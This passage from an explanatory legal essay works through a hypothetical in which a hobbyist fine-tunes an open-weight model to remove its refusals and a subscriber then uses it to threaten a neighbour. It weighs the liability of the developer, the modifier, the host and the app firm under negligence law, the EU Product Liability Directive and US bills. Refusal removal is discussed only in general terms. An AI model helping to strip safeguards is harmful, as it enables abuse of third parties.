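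Alder could foresee that somebody would remove Heron's refusals. But it had no dealings with the subscriber or the neighbour, and the neighbour would have to name a precaution that Alder should have taken. Nobody knows how to make refusals reliably survive fine-tuning, and filtering the training data wouldn't stop a model from learning to write threats. She could argue that Alder should have kept the weights private, but a court would probably reject that argument for a model like Heron. The victim of a biological attack would have a stronger case if Alder had skipped an inexpensive data filter.

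Marta is closer to the harm. She deliberately removed a protection and could foresee that some people would abuse the result. She would reply that she made Heron-Noir for fiction and that the subscriber chose to commit a crime. A later crime often breaks the legal link between carelessness and an injury. But a court may hold the careless person liable too if the conduct was careless because it risked that sort of crime.

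The host did not change the model or choose its purpose. The neighbour's claim against the host would be stronger if the host had ignored specific warnings about Heron-Noir, but Section 230 might still block it in the US.

The firm is the easiest to blame. It chose a model without refusals for a public app, could see every request and could have closed the subscriber's account. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for deciding when it is careless to skip a precaution:

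B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs the firm €2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an injury like the neighbour's from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is 0.08 × €30,000, or €2,400, so the firm should have paid for the filter. The formula would also count against Marta if she had weakened the refusals by accident, because a refusal test costs about a dollar in computing and is worth running if it has even a 1 in 30,000 chance of preventing such an injury.

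The firm couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors use no filters. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. Even voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore influence a verdict.

The neighbour must also show that she would have escaped at least some of the injury if the defendant had taken care. Every defendant can say that the subscriber could have written the threats without a model or used another model without safeguards. She might answer that few people would write hundreds of threats themselves. This answer is strongest against the firm, whose app the subscriber was already using. It is weaker against Marta, because the firm might have chosen a similar model if she had never published Heron-Noir.

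### Does a model count as a product?

Product liability can let a victim win compensation without proving carelessness. Under the EU's rules, the neighbour would have to prove only a defect, her injury and the link between them. But a model is a file of numbers, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a boy who had killed himself sued over a chatbot app. A Florida trial judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas its characters expressed.

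The judge also let the mother pursue Google as an alleged component maker. This could matter to developers of base models, but she had alleged that Google helped integrate its technology into the app, while Alder has never dealt with the firm. The parties later agreed to settle, so the ruling is weak authority for other cases.

EU lawmakers have answered most of the question. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, or introductory notes, mention AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. They also exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code. Once the firm has built Heron-Noir into its app, the weights are at least a component of a product. Before that, a defendant could argue that they are mere information,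 because they do nothing until a program runs them.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it commercially in the EU. If Alder released Heron there in 2025, the old rules will still apply to Heron in 2030. A substantially modified version counts as a new product, so the new rules can cover a derivative even if they don't cover its base model.

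### Whether the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Suppose Alder releases Heron in 2027. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Alder would probably not qualify if it gave Heron away to attract paying customers. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website. A university might qualify, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights, because the recitals describe open-source software as software with openly shared source code.

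Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

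This definition has no compute threshold, so a change costing $4 could meet it. Removing refusals increases the risk, but a careful base developer would predict in its risk assessment that people will do this. Oddly, the condition about foresight could then allow a modifier to argue that the change wasn't substantial.

Marta wouldn't be liable anyway if she published Heron-Noir as a hobby. A start-up that made the same change and sold the result could be liable as a manufacturer, unless it could prove that the defect was in a part of the product its change hadn't affected.

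Alder would argue that any defect arose after it released Heron. That defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within Alder's control, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to the modification. An MIT or Apache licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so the neighbour could argue that Alder consented.

Alder could point to a recital under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to added components merely by making it technically possible to add them or by not prohibiting them. But an open licence also grants permission. The narrower reading still seems more sensible, since Alder has no say over any particular change, but courts will have to decide. If they choose the broader one, developers will have a reason to forbid removing refusals, even if they risk losing their open-source status under the AI Act.

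### Who is left to sue

The neighbour's best claim under the directive is against the firm, which is the app's manufacturer and so is liable for defective components, including free ones. Under the recitals, a company that builds non-commercial open-source software into its product can be liable for defects in that software, but the software's author can't.

| Defendant | Negligence claim | Claim under the EU directive | Practical obstacle |
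|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Weak for threats | Possible if Heron was defective at release or Alder consented to the change | May have no assets in the EU |
| Marta | Plausible | None if she is a hobbyist | Anonymous, with little money |
| Jonas | Weak | None if he is a hobbyist | Anonymous, with little money |
| Host | Weak before a warning | Very unlikely | Legal protection for hosts |
| Firm | Strongest | Yes, if the app was defective | May be too small to pay |
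| Subscriber | Not needed, because the harm was deliberate | None | May be unable to pay |

The directive can make an online marketplace liable if consumers would think the marketplace supplied the product and it fails to identify a responsible business within a month. That rule applies to sites where consumers buy from traders, so it wouldn't normally cover a free download from Marta's page.

Even against the firm, the neighbour must show that the app was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. She could argue that people expect a writing app to refuse to threaten someone, as most chatbots do. The firm could reply that people can also write threats in a word processor. Under one recital, reasonably foreseeable use includes "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and threatening a neighbour isn't lawful. But if she proves a defect, the subscriber's crime doesn't reduce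 the firm's liability.

The directive is better suited to accidents. If the app told a diabetic subscriber to stop taking insulin, a court could find the app unsafe without having to consider a crime by anyone.

The neighbour would get some help with evidence. Once she presented a plausible claim, a court could order the firm to disclose relevant test results and logs. If the firm refused, the court would presume that the app was defective. If the technology made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court would presume a defect, or its link to her injury, once she showed that it was likely. The firm could try to rebut either presumption. These rules concern evidence held by defendants, so she would need other national laws to make the host reveal Marta's identity.

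If a court found both Alder and the firm liable, she could collect the full €30,000 from either, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. A licence that offered Heron "as is" and disclaimed liability for damage would not limit her claim.

She would be much worse off if the subscriber had run Jonas's copy on a laptop, because there would be no firm to sue. If Alder were outside the EU, she could in principle sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. But the AI Act doesn't require a representative for open-source models without systemic risk, so Alder might not have one.

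### Harm the directive doesn't cover

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which is why the neighbour's diagnosis matters. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or invasions of privacy on their own. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must compensate people for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

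The directive therefore covers many of the harms associated with derivative models only partly or not at all. A woman whose colleague makes fake nudes of her can't claim for the invasion of privacy alone, and a fraud victim can't claim for stolen savings. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital hit by a cyberattack can't, although an injured patient might be able to. These victims have to rely on other laws, which usually require them to prove fault.

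The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. However, the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't entitle victims like the neighbour to compensation.

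### Progress in Germany and Austria

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consulted on it until 12 November, but there was still no government bill by 4 December.

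A delay matters because victims can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret the existing 1988 product liability law as consistently with the directive as the law's wording allows. An injured Austrian might therefore have a harder case than a German with the same app and injury.

### American bills and modified models

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed several liability laws, but none had passed by early December 2026. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, deals with modification in the most detail. It would let victims sue an AI system's developer for carelessness, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Unlike the EU directive, it covers financial, reputational and emotional harm.

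A developer would not be strictly liable (liable without fault) for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". This is a user's deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor "reasonably anticipated". Removing Heron's refusals might not qualify, because such changes are so common that Alder could easily anticipate them, and an open licence arguably authorises them. In that case, Alder would lose this defence. Marta could avoid liability under the rule for people who make substantial modifications, although a court might still treat her as a developer for producing Heron-Noir.

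Alder would have other defences. To prove a defective design, a victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That would be difficult if the harm resulted from the model losing its refusals, but easier if it resulted from dangerous biological knowledge, which Alder could have filtered out. Victims might also argue that offering Heron only through an API was a reasonable alternative. If courts accepted this, almost any open release could be a defective design.

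The bill also allows the business that deployed a system to be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A firm that used a Chinese base model or an anonymous hobbyist's derivative would take on that risk, which would encourage it to choose models more carefully. But the law firm Barnes & Thornburg criticises the bill for applying to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier conduct. That is particularly harsh on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw models they released under the old rules.

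Other proposals cover developers more broadly or concentrate on AI agents:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg.
- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
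- Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, both in civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes.

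A duty to prevent foreseeable harm could require base developers to consider that others might remove a model's refusals. Under the bills on agents, a court would have to decide whether the "developer" of a modified agent is Alder, Marta or both.

Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but doesn't mention modified models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would suit an agent that breaks into a company's computers unprompted, but it fits Heron-Noir poorly because the model did what the subscriber asked.

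The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That makes new rules more likely, but does not settle how developers, modifiers and deployers would split the cost.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

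Who can prevent harm from a derivative model most cheaply depends on the harm. For threats, it is the firm, because it already sees the requests. Alder can best keep specialised biological knowledge out of a model, because it can filter the training data once for every later version. The author of an adapter that sexualises a real woman can prevent the harm at no cost by not publishing it. Hacker and Holweg's argument that the original developer can usually build in safeguards most cheaply is therefore convincing only for safeguards that survive modification.

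Liability also has little influence on people who have few assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose Marta has $20,000, and publishing her model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $1,000, but her own expected loss is at most $20. The threat of a lawsuit gives her no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If victims could identify only one modifier in ten, her expected loss would fall to at most $2.

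A company's assets similarly limit how much it can lose in a catastrophe. A developer worth $1 billion loses no more in a disaster that causes $50 billion in damage than in one that causes $1 billion.

### Strict liability for base developers

If Marta can't pay, lawmakers could make Alder pay even if it wasn't careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a state bill that would hold developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, liable in this way, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, each would be liable for the full amount, and they could then divide the cost according to how much each contributed.

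The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the bill, treats the release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts already apply to blasting with explosives. The comparison has some force, because the developer alone decides whether to release the weights and can't reverse the decision. Strict liability would make the developer consider every serious risk, even where a victim could never identify a careless step. The institute's companion product liability bill separately defines "substantial alteration" by someone other than the developer, which shows that its drafters saw a need to distinguish Alder's work from Marta's.

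The main drawback of making developers pay for all the harm is that it can deter open releases that benefit society, because an open developer can't charge for most of the good it does. Suppose Alder's open model, Heron, saves its users $100 million, causes $10 million of harm and earns Alder $5 million. Society gains, but Alder would lose $5 million if it had to pay for the harm, so it would keep Heron closed. A closed developer can raise prices to cover the risk and cut off dangerous customers.

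That is a good reason not to impose strict liability for ordinary harms like the neighbour's. It is weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, since the expected harm might exceed even very large benefits. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes therefore makes sense, although the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

### A safe harbour for developers who test

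A safe harbour protects a defendant from liability if it takes specified steps. Lawmakers could protect Alder from claims over derivatives if it had tested what Heron could do after hostile fine-tuning and acted on the results. This would remove one reason for developers to avoid testing, which is that finding a danger creates evidence that they knew about it.

The RISE Act, a Senate proposal, would protect developers from liability in return for disclosure. According to VentureBeat, developers would have to publish information about training data, evaluation methods and known failures, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw. They would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. But the disclosures wouldn't show how dangerous Heron could become without its refusals unless Alder had tested this.

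A full safe harbour could leave victims without compensation if the test later proved inadequate. A model that passed in 2027 might be much more dangerous by 2030, once modifiers had better training methods. A reliable standard is also hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework on similar grounds, because its severe-risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that don't yet exist.

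A presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity. A court could apply it if Alder had tested Heron properly, and a victim could rebut it by showing that the test was poor or that Alder had ignored a later warning. The presumption should cover only the kinds of harm Alder tested for, so a good result on a biology test would not be a reason to dismiss a claim about hacking.

### Hosts that ignore a warning

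Lawmakers could also make hosts pay for harm that happens after they receive a specific warning and do nothing. The EU's Digital Services Act partly does this, but a victim still needs another law that makes the host liable. In the US, Congress would probably have to change Section 230.

A complaint spares the host from searching three million files for a harmful one. But the host earns almost nothing from any single model, so it has little reason to investigate whether the complaint is justified. Suppose Heron-Noir brings in $1 a year, and keeping it after a complaint carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $30,000 judgment. The expected cost of keeping it is $3, so the host saves money by deleting the model even if the complaint is baseless. Companies could use complaints to get rivals' models removed, and governments could use them against models that discuss forbidden subjects.

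Liability after a warning is therefore most defensible for files with a narrow harmful purpose, such as an adapter for making sexual images of a named person. The uploader should be able to contest the complaint. For a general model like Heron-Noir, a court order would be a better trigger, because a judge would already have considered whether the model was unlawful.

### Compulsory insurance

Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that an injured person's compensation doesn't depend on the driver's savings. If the firm had to insure its app, the neighbour could collect on a successful claim even if the firm went bankrupt. An insurer could also charge less for an app with a good filter, which would give a firm with few assets a reason to install one.

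However, the most dangerous modifiers would be the least likely to buy insurance, leaving hobbyists who complied to pay for it. The rule would be harder to enforce than car insurance, because police can check a number plate but nobody can easily check whether an anonymous uploader has a policy. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because they have few past claims to learn from. A flaw in one popular base model could cause claims against thousands of derivatives at once, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of each other.

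Insurance is more practical for companies that sell access to models and for the largest base developers. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. This system works partly because there are few operators and the government licenses all of them. The EU directive doesn't require insurance, but the Commission must report on the availability of insurance in its first evaluation of the directive, due by the end of 2030.

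Insurance for companies wouldn't help someone harmed by a person who can't be found. Many countries compensate the victims of hit-and-run drivers from a fund that insurers finance. The EU directive allows member states to create similar schemes for victims of defective products when nobody liable can pay, preferably without using public money. A levy on large developers and companies that sell AI apps could finance such a fund. Careful companies would object to paying for strangers' wrongdoing. But if the subscriber had run Jonas's copy at home, the fund might be the neighbour's only realistic source of compensation. She would qualify only if its rules also covered crimes committed with a model that wasn't defective.
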